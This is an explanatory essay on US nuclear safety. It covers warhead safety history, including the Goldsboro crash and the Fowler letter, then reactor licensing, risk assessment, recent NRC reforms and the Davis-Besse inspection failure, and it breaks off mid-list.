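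Because the United States no longer carries out nuclear test explosions, designers are reluctant to make large changes to a warhead's nuclear parts. NNSA (2023) plans to certify the W87-1 without a new test by basing it on components it has already tested. The Department of Energy's *FY 2027 Congressional Justification* shows that the warhead was still in development in 2026.

Another warhead, the W80-4, will go on a new cruise missile for bombers. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *W80-4 Life Extension Program enters Phase 6.4, production engineering* describes a design that keeps the existing insensitive explosive and adds modern safety features. NNSA's *Learn more about Nuclear Stockpile* gives the end of September 2027 as the target for finishing the first warhead.

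Cost and development time also limit what engineers can add. NNSA has finished upgrading the B61-12 bomb, which Weaver expected to receive new strong links and weak links. But Weaver reported in 2014 that officials had set aside more substantial safety proposals for the bomb because they would cost too much and take too long to develop.

The Department of Defense maintains that every American warhead meets the numerical safety requirements, even though some types lack some of the safety features. Most participants at a 2012 workshop on weapon safety, held by two American scientific organisations, were not greatly worried about the existing warheads. They were more concerned about security and about who could order or trigger a launch. Outsiders cannot check much of this, because the 1990 panel's assessments of individual weapons and part of NNSA's safety case for the W87-1 are classified.

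## Near-miss detonations and how slowly the weapons were fixed

No American nuclear weapon has caused an accidental nuclear explosion. But for years bombers carried weapons without strong links or weak links, and some of those bombers crashed. Engineers' later reports show how close some of the weapons came to a nuclear explosion.

### Two bombs at Goldsboro

On 24 January 1961, a B-52 carrying two Mark 39 hydrogen bombs was flying over North Carolina as part of the programme that kept armed bombers in the air. Each bomb had a yield of about four megatons, more than 250 times that of the Hiroshima bomb. *Information Supplied by Nuclear Weapons Historian Chuck Hansen* reports that a wing tank leaked 37,000 pounds of fuel in two minutes. The right wing then failed, and both bombs fell out near Goldsboro as the aircraft broke up. Five of the eight crew members survived.

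The Goldsboro bombs were of the sealed type, so they had nuclear cores. Wellerstein (2013), in *The final switch*, suggests that people who believe they had none are thinking of a different bomb, which another crew dropped near Savannah, Georgia, in 1958.

In a real attack, the crew would have pulled out a safety pin with a cord that ran to the cockpit and turned an electrical switch in the bomb from "safe" to "armed". Once the bomb fell away, the rest was automatic. A generator supplied power, sensors checked the air pressure, a parachute opened, and a timer turned on the high-voltage battery. When the bomb hit the ground, the impact crushed a switch, which sent the firing signal.

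The first bomb went through nearly all of these steps. Its pin could come out only if pulled sideways, and the bomb bay twisted enough to pull it. The parachute opened, the timer ran, the battery came on, and the crush switch sent the firing signal. But the electrical switch was still at "safe", so the bomb did not explode, and it landed almost undamaged. This conclusion comes from two 1961 Sandia reports, and the National Security Archive (2022) has published versions of them with far more detail than the government had previously released.

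The second bomb's parachute never opened, so its timer did not run and its high-voltage battery stayed off. The bomb broke apart when it hit the ground, and a part containing uranium sank so deep into wet farmland that the Air Force gave up digging at 50 feet and bought the right to stop anyone else from digging there. According to the official summary that Stevens reproduces, there was no explosion, but Richard Brodie wrote in a 1987 Sandia history that the bomb's conventional explosive detonated. Investigators found this bomb's switch pointing to "armed". The impact had turned the switch, but had also damaged the electrical contacts that the bomb needed to fire.

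### Whether the switch was enough

One of the two interpretations in an internal Sandia film about the accident is that the bomb "worked exactly like designed". The switch was meant to prevent an explosion that the crew had not ordered, and it did. The other devices were supposed to operate when the bomb fell from an aircraft, so counting them all as failed safeguards is misleading.

The other view in the film is that every switch but one had operated. Parker Jones, who supervised nuclear weapons safety at Sandia, agreed in a memo of October 1969. He was correcting a popular account that had exaggerated the bomb's yield, but he found the danger real. He wrote that "one simple, dynamo-technology, low voltage switch" had prevented a catastrophe. He concluded that the bomb "did not possess adequate safety for the airborne alert role", according to *B-52 Crash Nearly Caused Nuclear Explosion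 Over North Carolina* (2013). The public learned of the memo only in 2013, when the writer Eric Schlosser gave it to *The Guardian*, according to the Californian radio station KVPR (2013).

Jones distrusted the switch because similar switches had moved to "armed" by accident. Sandia's engineers knew of more than thirty incidents in which one had moved unintentionally. In several cases, a short circuit or a mistake had set a bomb's switch to "armed", and crews had flown with it in that position.

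Jones's "one switch away" claim was about the first bomb. Some critics object that the bomb whose switch read "armed" had no high voltage and so was not close to exploding, which is true but applies only to the second bomb. Others argue that a nuclear bomb is very hard to set off by accident, because all of its explosive has to fire at the same moment. Wellerstein replies that this is irrelevant here, because the bomb's own firing system was sending the signal that would have fired all the explosive at once.

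A better objection is that the first bomb might not have reached its full yield. An encyclopaedia article, *1961 Goldsboro B 52 crash*, notes that neither bomb had released its tritium, a gas that boosts the nuclear reaction. Without tritium, the explosion could have been much smaller. But if the tritium stayed in place only because the switch was set to "safe", arming the switch would also have released the tritium.

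The second bomb is good evidence that the switch was fragile, because hitting the ground at full speed turned its identical switch to "armed". A parachute would have softened the landing, but it would also have let the timer turn on the high-voltage battery. So a bomb that fell hard enough to turn its switch was unlikely to have the electrical power to explode. This coincidence would not have helped if a short circuit had armed the first bomb's switch before the bomb left the aircraft. Jones therefore seems right that the bomb should not have depended on the switch alone, even though the switch worked.

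Robert McNamara, who had become Secretary of Defense only days before the accident, similarly said at a 1963 meeting that only the "slightest margin of chance" had prevented a nuclear explosion in North Carolina and another in a Texas crash.

The first repair was to remove the cords that had pulled out the safety pins. General Thomas Power, the head of Strategic Air Command, had wanted to get rid of the cords in 1959, according to the National Security Archive, and a programme to remove them was under way when the bomber crashed. After the crash, the Air Force took this type of bomb out of service until it had removed them. Stevens knew of no procedure for checking that such repairs were made promptly. The next routine safety review would catch a missed repair, but that was usually years away.

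### Palomares, Thule and Damascus

In January 1966, a B-52 collided with its refuelling tanker over Palomares in Spain, killing seven of the eleven people aboard the two aircraft. The conventional explosive in two of the B-52's four bombs detonated on impact. The blasts scattered plutonium but did not set off a nuclear explosion, and the United States removed about 1,400 tons of contaminated soil and plants. Searchers did not recover another bomb from the sea until April. The accident was the first to contaminate a wide area, and the American government had to negotiate with Spain over how much contamination could remain. Strategic Air Command then reduced its airborne alert but did not end it.

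On 21 January 1968, another B-52 crashed on the ice about seven miles from Thule, an American air base in Greenland. The explosive in its bombs detonated, and the clean-up crew removed 237,000 cubic feet of contaminated ice, snow, water and wreckage. Weaver records that the airborne alert ended for good the next day.

Ending the flights was very effective, even though it did not change the bombs' design and crews still kept loaded bombers ready on the ground. The House Armed Services Committee's panel found in 1990 that no American weapon had scattered plutonium in an accident since the flights stopped. The change was also fairly easy to make, because the flights were expensive and missiles had taken over the most urgent targets.

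In September 1980, a repairman working on a Titan II missile near Damascus, Arkansas, dropped a heavy wrench socket, which fell seventy feet, bounced and made a fuel tank leak. About eight and a half hours later, the fuel vapour exploded inside the silo, killing one person. The warhead remained intact and no radioactive material escaped.

An earlier silo accident happened in South Dakota in 1964, when someone checking a Minuteman missile's electronics repeatedly removed and reinserted a fuse. This fired a small rocket, which knocked the warhead 75 feet to the floor. Sandia's investigators thought a careless recovery could also have been dangerous, because static electricity from the crane might have reached the warhead.

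### What the burned circuit boards showed

After Thule, Stevens's new safety department at Sandia tried to calculate how a weapon's electrical system would behave in an accident. To avoid problems with secrecy, the engineers tested their computer program on the wiring of an imaginary electric stove, but even the stove could fail in too many ways for them to analyse.

They also hoped to write a handbook on how each material behaves in a fire. From 1969 to 1972 they tested plastic-coated wires and then circuit boards sealed in plastic. Designers had relied on the plastic to keep circuits apart, but it conducted electricity once it charred. Every sealing plastic they tested could cause short circuits this way within a certain range of temperatures and times. A safety switch was little use in a fire if electricity could bypass it through the charred plastic.

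The engineers found the same kind of fault in the nuclear version of the Walleye, a guided bomb that had just gone into production. Only about five existed, so Sandia urged the government to recall them, and workers fitted fuses to prevent the fault. Weapons already in service in large numbers were much harder to fix.

### The Fowler letter

In late 1973, Robert Peurifoy, Sandia's new director of weapon development, reviewed the bombs and missiles that aircraft carried and decided that they needed urgent repairs. His plan first met resistance inside Sandia. When a colleague presented it to senior managers in February 1974, two vice-presidents successfully argued against it, saying that it would imply that Sandia's earlier work was imperfect and would waste money on old weapons that new ones would soon replace.

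Peurifoy's superior, Glenn Fowler, decided to put the concerns on record anyway. In November 1974 he wrote to General Ernest Graves, who ran the Atomic Energy Commission's weapons programme. Sandia National Laboratories' *Final Development Report for the B61-7 Bomb* (1985) reprints the letter. Fowler explained that designers had expected most of these weapons to spend their lives in storage. Since the early 1960s, the Air Force had instead kept many of them on aircraft, where they were more likely to be in a fire or receive stray electricity. He wanted to retire seven types or refit them with strong and weak links:

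- the Genie air-to-air rocket
- the Hound Dog missile
- the anti-submarine version of the B57 bomb
- the B53 bomb
- early versions of the B61 bomb
- the Short-Range Attack Missile (SRAM), with its W69 warhead
- the Walleye

Fowler proposed replacing several other bombs with new designs. Until the work was finished, Sandia wanted the government to keep these weapons on alert only for missions that were absolutely necessary.

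Stevens says that officials mostly delayed by demanding detailed studies. Graves and Donald Cotter, the Pentagon's senior official for atomic energy, went to Sandia to see a display of burned and crushed weapon parts. According to Stevens, they "reacted so angrily to the briefing that their comments defied reason." The National Security Archive explains that defence officials saw the presentation as a challenge to how they managed the weapons.

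A joint study of the whole stockpile followed in 1975 and 1976. Brodie's history, which the National Security Archive summarizes, records that the analysts could not predict when some accidents would cause a nuclear explosion or show how unsafe a given weapon was. This could have been a reason to replace the entire stockpile, but senior officials decided that, since no weapon had yet detonated by accident, they could do more studies and make improvements gradually.

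Sandia's engineers disliked this approach and drew up their own list of repairs. Some needed no new hardware. For the Genie, a 1977 draft suggested a rule against loading it on aircraft in peacetime. The Pentagon accepted Sandia's recommendations in principle in 1979. A presidential task group later complained that modifications had not begun until 1984, though engineers had identified the technical means in 1973.

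New equipment did not always solve the problem either. The new B61-5 bomb went to NATO bases for use on F-4 fighters. These ageing aircraft could not send the signal that opened one of the bomb's two strong links. Stevens wanted the ground crew to send the signal as late as possible, but the Air Force bypassed that strong link when crews loaded the bomb, so the bomb had only one of its two main safeguards the whole time it was on alert.

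### Taking the W69 off alert

The W69 warhead stayed on alert bombers for more than fifteen years after Fowler's letter. A bomber could have caught fire during an engine-start drill, or another aircraft could have crashed into it while landing. Either accident could have scattered plutonium or even caused a nuclear explosion.

In February 1988, Peurifoy wrote to the Department of Energy to invite the officials responsible for nuclear weapons to a briefing on the older weapons, but got no reply. The next month, Sandia's president, Irwin Welber, raised the matter with the department's under-secretary, who agreed that it was serious. Stevens describes the letters officials then exchanged as evasive. A review panel under Gordon Moe warned in July that attention to safety had waned. Welber wrote again before he retired in 1989, but softened his letter and sent it to a less senior official, who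 did not answer.

The breakthrough came partly by luck. In April 1989, Senator John Glenn was in New Mexico to campaign for a colleague, and Sandia briefed him. He asked whether the new Secretary of Energy knew about the problem and offered to raise it with him. In spring 1990, members of Congress questioned the directors of the three weapons laboratories about the W69 warhead. In late May, *The Washington Post* reported that the Pentagon had decided to leave the missile on alert. Secretary of Defense Dick Cheney ordered it off the bombers in June. A government safety study confirmed in July that the missile was not safe enough, and Cheney made the ban permanent in December.

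That month, Drell's panel published its report through the House Armed Services Committee. It found that only 52% of American weapons had the modern electrical safety design at the start of 1990. The rest did not meet Walske's standards. The panel also thought that taking the W69 off alert and keeping it in reserve was not enough, because crews would load it again in a crisis, when they would be under the most stress.

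### Why the repairs took so long

The lack of an accidental detonation made the problem look less urgent. Weaver describes overconfidence within the weapons programme, and notes that after accidents the military told the public that a nuclear explosion was "essentially impossible". Drell's panel wanted officials to have to show that a weapon was safe, instead of waiting for evidence that it was not. It also proposed "red teams", groups of experts who would look for flaws in each weapon and could take unresolved disputes directly to the Secretaries of Defense and Energy.

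Readiness usually came before safety. The panel found that money had gone to new weapons before repairs, and that old weapons had stayed in service while the armed forces waited for replacements. The service that used a weapon always chaired the group that reviewed its safety and usually supplied most of the members, which the panel considered a conflict of interest.

But the need to keep weapons on alert was also a reason to fix them. An April 1975 paper that Sandia National Laboratories reprinted points out that the accidents at Palomares and Thule had already ended the airborne alert, and that an accidental nuclear explosion could lead to much tighter restrictions.

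Secrecy made it harder for outsiders to press for repairs. In the late 1950s, even Sandia's analysts had trouble getting accident data from the armed services. The public could not read Jones's memo for more than forty years, and the published version of Stevens's history still leaves out his comments on Goldsboro.

The W69 case suggests that publicity helped, because private warnings had failed since 1974 and Cheney acted within weeks of the newspaper story. But the Cold War was also ending, which made it easier to take the missile off alert. Secrecy can't explain the first refusal in 1974, because the Sandia managers who rejected the repairs had access to the evidence.

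## Licensing a reactor

Reactor regulators already put the burden of proof on those who say a plant is safe, as Drell's panel wanted for nuclear weapons. An American company must persuade the NRC that a power reactor is safe before running it, and the NRC can refuse a license without proof that the plant is dangerous.

Under the traditional procedure, the company applies twice. When Long Mott Energy asked to build four reactors in Texas, the NRC explained that a construction permit would let it build the plant, but running the plant would need a separate operating licence. Since 1989, companies have also been able to apply for a single combined licence. In March 2026 the NRC added another route, Part 53, whose standards do not assume any particular type of reactor.

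### What the applicant has to show

The applicant starts from the general design criteria, a list of about 55 requirements that the AEC adopted in 1971. Most state what a plant must be able to do and leave the method to the designer. One requires two independent ways of controlling the chain reaction, based on different principles. Another requires electricity from both the grid and the site.

The applicant then has to show that the plant could withstand a set of design-basis accidents. For a water-cooled reactor, the best known is a sudden break in the largest cooling pipe. Analysts calculate how hot the fuel gets as the water escapes, assuming that the plant has also lost outside power and that one important component has failed. The metal tubes around the fuel must stay below 2,200°F (about 1,200°C), because hotter metal reacts quickly with steam and turns brittle. The evidence comes from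 experiments on heated fuel rods and scale models, and from computer programs that engineers have checked against those experiments. This method doesn't require anyone to calculate how likely the accident is. Its weakness is that a plant can pass every test and still fail in an accident that isn't on the list.

All of this goes into a safety analysis report, which also covers earthquake and flood hazards at the site and how the company will run the plant. The company submits a preliminary version with its application for a construction permit and a final version with its application for an operating licence.

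NRC engineers compare the report with the rules, send the applicant questions and sometimes repeat the calculations with their own programs. If the applicant cannot answer a question, the engineers can withhold their approval. They are looking for "reasonable assurance" that the plant will adequately protect the public, a legal standard that no one has turned into a number. (The safety goals of 1986 guide the NRC's decisions but do not define this standard.)

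### Independent experts and a public hearing

The staff's draft findings next go to the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a group of up to 15 part-time experts who report directly to the NRC's commissioners. The committee's legal role grew out of a dispute in 1956, when a group of companies applied to build a sodium-cooled reactor in Michigan. The committee reported internally that it lacked the information to tell whether the reactor could run safely, but the AEC issued a conditional construction permit anyway. Congress responded in 1957 by requiring the committee to review every power reactor application and publish its reports (Bowen, Ponangi and Meserve, 2026, *Improving the Efficiency of NRC Power Reactor Licensing*).

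In 1961 the Supreme Court upheld the permit to build the Michigan reactor because the Atomic Energy Commission could still refuse an operating licence. The commission later granted the licence. In 1966 a loose metal plate blocked some of the reactor's coolant and part of the fuel melted, but nobody was hurt.

The staff mostly check a design against one rule after another, while the committee looks at the plant as a whole. In 1959 the committee would not accept a novel reactor at Piqua, Ohio, without a more substantial containment system, and the applicant agreed to add one. In 2020 it found NuScale's small reactor design safe enough overall but pointed to several unresolved risks. One was that the neutron-absorbing boron in the cooling water might become diluted and let the chain reaction restart. NuScale's next version dealt with these problems.

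The committee can only advise, and the commissioners decide when it disagrees with the staff. But in the 2023 financial year it reported that the NRC had adopted or would adopt about 85% of its recommendations in full and the rest in part. Bowen and colleagues praise this system, and one of them, Meserve, is a former chairman of the NRC, but the design changes they describe are easy to verify.

People with a stake in the outcome, such as neighbours of the plant, can ask for a hearing before a panel of judges. They must first identify a specific dispute and offer some support for their position. Under the NRC's *§ 2.325 Burden of proof*, the applicant then has the burden of proof unless the presiding officer orders otherwise. Both sides submit documents and expert testimony, and the applicant wins if the evidence makes its position more likely than not. The law also requires a hearing on every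 construction permit, even if nobody objects, at which the commissioners question the staff about whether their review was good enough. The NRC's *Increased Flexibility in the Mandatory Hearing Process* (2026) relaxed the procedure for these mandatory hearings in April 2026.

A successful applicant gets a licence with conditions that limit temperatures and pressures and list the equipment that must be in working order. If a backup generator breaks down, for example, the operator must repair it within a fixed time, often a few days, or shut down the reactor. NRC inspectors check that the operator keeps to these conditions.

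Once the NRC has issued the licence, part of the burden of proof moves from the applicant to the NRC. To require an improvement beyond adequate protection, the NRC has to show that the change would make the plant substantially safer and would be worth the cost. It may therefore have to substantiate a doubt that the applicant would have had to resolve before licensing.

### Barriers and backup systems

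A reactor's defence in depth begins with the fuel, a hard ceramic that traps most of the radioactive material. The metal tubes that hold the fuel, the steel vessel and the containment building are three more barriers between that material and the public.

Heat from the fuel threatens every barrier. Just after shutdown, the fuel in a large reactor still produces about 7% of its full heat, or roughly 200 megawatts. A day later it produces about 15 megawatts, still enough to melt the fuel, so the barriers depend on backup systems. If the main pumps stop, other pumps take over. Many plants drive some of these with electric motors and others with steam so that a power failure cannot stop them all. Emergency systems inject water at high pressure after a small leak and at low pressure after a large one. These systems get electricity from the grid, or from diesel generators if the grid fails. Batteries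 can run the most important instruments and valves for a few hours.

Engineers used to treat the containment building as independent of the other three barriers. By the mid-1960s, companies were planning reactors so large that if the core melted through those barriers, it might break through the building too. The AEC then relied more heavily on emergency cooling to keep the core from melting.

The backup systems can also fail together. In March 1975, a worker checking for air leaks with a candle at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama set fire to the foam around some cables. The fire burned about 1,600 cables and disabled one reactor's emergency cooling, including systems that were supposed to be independent. Operators improvised with other pumps to keep the core covered with water.

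Some new designs rely on "functional containment" instead of a conventional containment building. For the gas-cooled reactors at Long Mott, the NRC lists the barriers as the fuel kernel, the coatings on each fuel particle, the material that holds the particles together, and the boundary around the helium coolant. Supporters argue that the particles can survive any temperature the reactor is likely to reach. When the NRC approved construction, the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group that often criticises the nuclear industry, objected in a statement headed *Approval of Construction of Four Containment-Free Reactors*. Functional containment still has several barriers, but a manufacturing fault could weaken the coatings on many particles at once, so its reliability depends heavily on how well the factory checks its fuel.

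### Calculating the chance of core damage

Analysts work out whether the plant would survive a design-basis accident. In a probabilistic risk assessment, they estimate how often the plant would fail to survive an accident, counting every kind they can think of. They begin with an initiating event, such as the loss of the main cooling pumps, and draw a tree that branches at each safety system according to whether it works or fails.

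Suppose a reactor loses its main pumps once every ten years. The backup pumps fail to start once in 1,000 attempts. If they fail, an emergency injection system can still cool the core, but it fails once in 100 attempts.

| Backup pumps | Emergency injection | Frequency per reactor-year | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work | Not needed | 0.1 × 0.999 = 0.0999 | Core safe |
| Fail | Works | 0.1 × 0.001 × 0.99 = 0.000099 | Core safe |
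| Fail | Fails | 0.1 × 0.001 × 0.01 = 0.000001 | Core damage |

The core damage frequency from this event is 1 in a million per reactor-year, a hundred times lower than the NRC's subsidiary figure of 1 in 10,000. A real assessment adds up the frequencies of thousands of such sequences. Analysts calculate each system's failure rate using a second kind of diagram, a fault tree, in which they trace the failure back to individual valves, switches and human errors.

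The result can be badly wrong if the tree leaves something out. Suppose the plant is on a river, and once in 10,000 years a flood disables the main pumps, the backup pumps and the emergency injection together. The flood alone adds 1 in 10,000 per year to the core damage frequency, so the true figure is about a hundred times the calculated one, even though every number in the table is correct.

Modern assessments include floods, fires and common-cause failures, but analysts have to think of them first and then estimate their frequency from very little data. Human actions are even harder to model. An operator's failure to start a pump is easy to represent as a branch in an event tree, but an operator may also misread the instruments and switch off a working system, which can happen in far more ways. Assessments usually leave out sabotage because saboteurs choose the time and method, so their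 success does not follow a failure rate. There is also no good way to quantify the effect of managers postponing repairs.

### The Reactor Safety Study

The method is now routine, but regulators were slow to trust it, as Thomas Wellock, the NRC's historian, describes in *Safe Enough?* (2021). In the 1950s and 1960s, they relied on design-basis accidents and on expert judgement that anything worse was not credible. By the early 1970s, Congress and the public wanted to know how unlikely the worse accidents were, and in 1972 the AEC asked Norman Rasmussen, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to find out.

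Rasmussen's team studied two plants, one of each main American type, and published its final *Reactor Safety Study* in 1975. The study estimated that a core would melt about once in 20,000 reactor-years, or once every 200 years among a hundred reactors, which was more often than many engineers had assumed. But the team expected most meltdowns to kill few people or none. It also found that small leaks, equipment faults and human errors contributed more to the risk than the huge pipe break that was the main focus of licensing.

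The study's summary, which got much more attention than its methods, claimed that a hundred reactors were no more likely to kill a thousand people than a falling meteor was. In 1978 a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis concluded that the study had greatly understated its uncertainties. The group could not tell whether the study's probabilities were too high or too low, but it considered the method sound and wanted the NRC to use it more. In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the summary.

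Two months later, a valve stuck open at Three Mile Island, and operators who misunderstood what was happening cut back the emergency cooling. About half the core melted. Rasmussen's team had warned about this kind of accident, a small leak made worse by human error, which regulators had neglected in licensing. The accident was good evidence that the team's method could find dangers that the list of design-basis accidents missed, though one accident could not confirm the team's figures.

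The NRC then gradually adopted risk assessment. In 1988 it asked every operator to look for weaknesses in its own plant, and in 1995 its policy became to use risk assessment wherever the data and methods were good enough, alongside the older rules. Critics had once suspected the method of making reactors look safe, but it was now revealing real faults. Operators came to like it too, partly because it could show that some expensive requirements did little for safety, which helped them argue for looser rules.

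### Fixed rules and goals

The temperature limit of 2,200°F is a prescriptive rule because it sets the exact result an applicant must meet. Such rules are easy to check, and they apply equally to all applicants. They also let a regulator use decades of experience with similar plants without arguing each point again. But they fit new designs poorly. A sodium-cooled reactor has no high-pressure water to lose, so a rule about water escaping from a broken pipe makes little sense for it, and the applicant has to ask for an exemption. An operator can also follow every rule and still overlook a danger that none of them covers.

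Under a goal-based rule, the regulator sets the aim and the applicant argues that its design achieves it. Britain relies more on this approach. Its operators must present a safety case, a documented argument, backed by evidence, that the plant is safe enough for its stated use and that they have reduced the risk as far as is reasonably practicable. This makes operators think about their own plants, and the approach also works for designs that the rule-makers did not anticipate. But a new design has the least operating experience behind it, so the regulator has to judge the argument mostly on analysis, and needs staff as expert as the company's to notice what is missing.

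American licensing has always mixed the two. The recent changes move it towards goals and risk assessment, and give reviewers less time to judge the arguments.

### The Commission's reforms

On 23 May 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which directed the NRC to rewrite its regulations and set an 18-month limit for reviewing new reactors. Bowen and colleagues calculate that the eight projects granted combined licences since 2000 waited 85 months on average, although some companies caused part of the delay by changing their choice of reactor.

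The largest proposal came on 1 July 2026 and combines 17 measures in 553 pages. According to POWER's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*, the NRC would define design-basis events so that applicants concentrate on "credible, realistic risks", with thresholds based on data. Applicants could propose alternatives to fixed numerical limits and explain in the application itself why they depart from a general design criterion. For example, they would not always have to analyse a control rod shooting out of the core if another accident were more relevant to their design. Operators could also use risk assessment to show that a change to their plant does not need the NRC's prior approval.

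The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, argued that the existing rules had not kept pace with technology and that exemptions were inefficient and unpredictable. According to POWER, the NRC would keep "reasonable assurance" as its standard and use risk assessment to supplement the older analysis. Nieh hoped the commissioners would consider a final version around the end of 2026 or early 2027.

The argument about exemptions is convincing for reactors that do not use water. The data-based thresholds are more worrying, because the rarest accidents have the least data. A flood worse than any on record might not count as "credible", but in the event tree above, such a flood accounted for nearly all the risk.

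A second proposal, of 339 pages, followed in September, with 30 days after publication for public comment. *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (Hale, 2026) lists the proposal's main changes, including a more graded approach to earthquakes, more flexibility in licensing control-room staff, and no expiry date for standard design approvals. According to *A ‘wholesale revision’ of US nuclear rules is on the table* (Martucci, 2026), the NRC would also require fewer reports of non-emergency events. That would reduce paperwork, but much of the evidence a regulator can learn from before a serious accident comes from minor events. In a separate proposal, which Martucci calls particularly controversial, the NRC would stop requiring operators to keep radiation doses as low as reasonably achievable and would rely on fixed limits instead.

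The critics' main example is a sodium-cooled reactor that TerraPower, a company co-founded by Bill Gates, plans to build at Kemmerer, Wyoming. NRC staff finished reviewing its construction permit nine months before the expected date of August 2026. In the Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC’s Rushed Approval of Bill Gates’ Experimental Wyoming Nuclear Reactor* (2025), the physicist Edwin Lyman argued that they could have done so only by ignoring safety problems or putting them off until the operating licence. He pointed out that the staff "did not come to a final determination" on whether the plant's functional containment was adequate. He thought that if they later decided it was not, adding a containment building to a half-built plant would be "utterly impractical". The NRC issued the permit in March 2026.

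A careful review can be fast when reviewers have already evaluated a similar design. The NRC took 18.4 months to complete its safety evaluation of Hermes, a Kairos Power reactor, and 10.2 months for Hermes 2, which uses the same type of design. But Kemmerer is the first of its kind, so its reviewers had no earlier evaluation to build on. Lyman is right that postponing a question about containment is riskier than postponing one about a valve, because the company can replace a valve later. The NRC can still refuse the operating licence, as the AEC could in Michigan, but by then the plant would already have cost billions of dollars.

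Two further rules became final in October. The first lets companies use evidence from demonstration reactors authorised by the Department of Energy or the Department of War (the new name for the Department of Defense). Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026) reports that the NRC, after receiving 136 comments, clarified that applicants remain responsible for meeting every requirement. They must also identify any differences in design, site or hazards between the demonstration reactor and the commercial one. The rule was due to take effect 30 days after publication, around the end of November.

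Critics doubt that the other departments' approvals are as reliable as the NRC's. In *Breaking News Discovery of Rewritten Nuclear Safety, Security Directives*, the Union of Concerned Scientists accuses the Department of Energy of secretly replacing hundreds of pages of detailed requirements with vague standards. The applicant still formally carries the burden of proof, but the executive order, as the NRC summarises it, tells the agency to concentrate on new risks instead of revisiting those that the other departments have already addressed. If reviewers follow that instruction closely, the NRC could miss a mistake by the Department of Energy, and the two reviews would no longer be independent.

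The second October rule sets schedules for contested hearings, with a target of about a year for most cases and six months for the simplest. Hearings used to wait until the staff had finished their technical review, but will now begin as soon as the judges accept a dispute. The standards for a licence stay the same, and Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases* (2026) quotes Nieh as saying the rule "preserves public participation". However, opponents may now have to prepare their case before they can read the staff's full findings. The rule was due to take effect in early December and apply to hearing opportunities that open from then on.

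In November the NRC narrowed the work of its advisory committee to safety-significant issues, especially "truly novel or noteworthy" ones. The committee's chairman, Greg Halnon, supported the change in Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026). The committee will no longer automatically review licence renewals, of which the NRC expects 85, and will need the commissioners' approval to start its own general safety studies. *The NRC Just Cut Its Reactor Review Board Down to Statutory Minimums* (Gayed, 2026), an investor newsletter, welcomes the change, describing the committee's previous role as that of a second regulator repeating the staff's work. The public can comment until 17 December, and the rule takes effect on 1 February 2027 unless the NRC withdraws it in response to significant adverse comments.

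The change will probably not make licensing much faster. Bowen and colleagues found that the committee's reviews took only about 3% to 11% of the time needed to license new reactors. Gayed reports that the NRC estimates that ending the committee's reviews of renewals saves 87.5 hours per renewal, or about 7,400 hours in all. The NRC expects to save ten times as much by cutting back the committee's reviews of the agency's safety research, which do not delay any application.

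Bowen and colleagues agreed that the advisory committee could skip some reviews, such as those of designs it has already approved, and that the NRC could reconsider the requirement for renewals. But they wanted the committee to choose which reviews to skip, because they thought its independence helped protect the NRC from political pressure. A bill that a House committee approved unanimously in September 2026 takes that approach. It would let the advisory committee decline any application that raises no new or noteworthy issues (Finan, 2026, *Nuclear Regulatory Reform Beyond the Permitting Bill*). Under the November rule, the commissioners instead decide whether the advisory committee reviews a renewal or begins a general study. The difference would matter most when the experts have doubts and the commissioners want to go ahead, as in 1956.

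## Inspecting reactors and maintaining a safety culture

A licence shows only that the regulator was satisfied with a plant when it opened. The plant may run for 40 years or more, while its pipes corrode, its experienced staff retire and its managers come under pressure to save money, so the NRC keeps inspecting it. But inspectors can see a warning sign without understanding it, so safety also depends on how seriously the operator's staff take such signs.

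### How the NRC grades a plant

At least two NRC inspectors work full-time at every operating American plant. These resident inspectors watch tests, walk through the buildings and read the operator's records. Specialists from regional offices visit to inspect areas such as engineering or radiation protection. Every quarter, the operator sends the NRC performance indicators, including the number of unplanned shutdowns and the amount of coolant leaking from the reactor.

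NRC staff give each indicator and each inspection finding a colour for its importance to safety: green for very low, white for low, yellow for moderate and red for high. The colours determine how closely the agency watches the plant. The NRC's *Operating Reactor Assessment Program* (2026), the manual for this system, divides plants into five columns:

| Column | What puts a plant there | What the NRC does |
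|---|---|---|
| 1 | Only green results, or white findings that the operator identified itself | Carries out routine inspections |
| 2 | Other white results | Checks whether the operator has understood the causes |
| 3 | One yellow result | Inspects more widely and asks whether a poor safety culture contributed |
| 4 | Several yellow results or one red | Reviews the whole plant, assesses its safety culture and considers a shutdown order |
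| 5 | The NRC no longer trusts the operator to protect the public | Orders a shutdown |

Few plants get past the second column. Nuclear Engineering International's *NRC issues 2025 reactor report* lists 90 of 95 reactors in the first column and five in the second for 2025. Shutdown orders are even rarer. By 2004, the NRC had issued only one for an operating plant in its 28-year history, at Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania in 1987, after it found control-room staff asleep on duty.

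The system makes the NRC's response predictable and directs inspectors to the plants with the worst results. But a plant can have many small symptoms of one large problem and still get only green ratings.

### The hole at Davis-Besse

In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found a hole the size of a pineapple in the lid of the reactor vessel. Cooling water, which contains boric acid in this type of reactor, had leaked through cracks in some of the tubes that pass through the lid, and the acid had eaten through about six inches of steel. Only a thin stainless-steel lining held back the high-pressure water, and it had begun to bulge and crack. If the lining had burst, the reactor would have lost coolant, and if the emergency systems had also failed, the core would probably have melted.

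The corrosion had gone on for at least four years. GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), an investigation by Congress's audit office, describes what the inspectors could have noticed in that time:

- Leakage that nobody could trace had risen from about 0.06 gallons a minute to as much as 0.8. Most of it came from a faulty valve, but after workers repaired the valve in 1999, the rate stayed between 0.15 and 0.25.
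- Workers had to clean boric acid out of the building's air coolers 28 times between late 1998 and May 2001. Before 1998, they had seldom needed to clean them.
- Boric acid clogged the radiation monitors hundreds of times, and their filters also collected rust. NRC inspectors described this as a "distraction to plant personnel".
- In 2000, a company official took photographs of rust-coloured acid on the lid to one of the resident inspectors. The inspector did not remember seeing them, but told GAO that they would not have seemed significant at the time.

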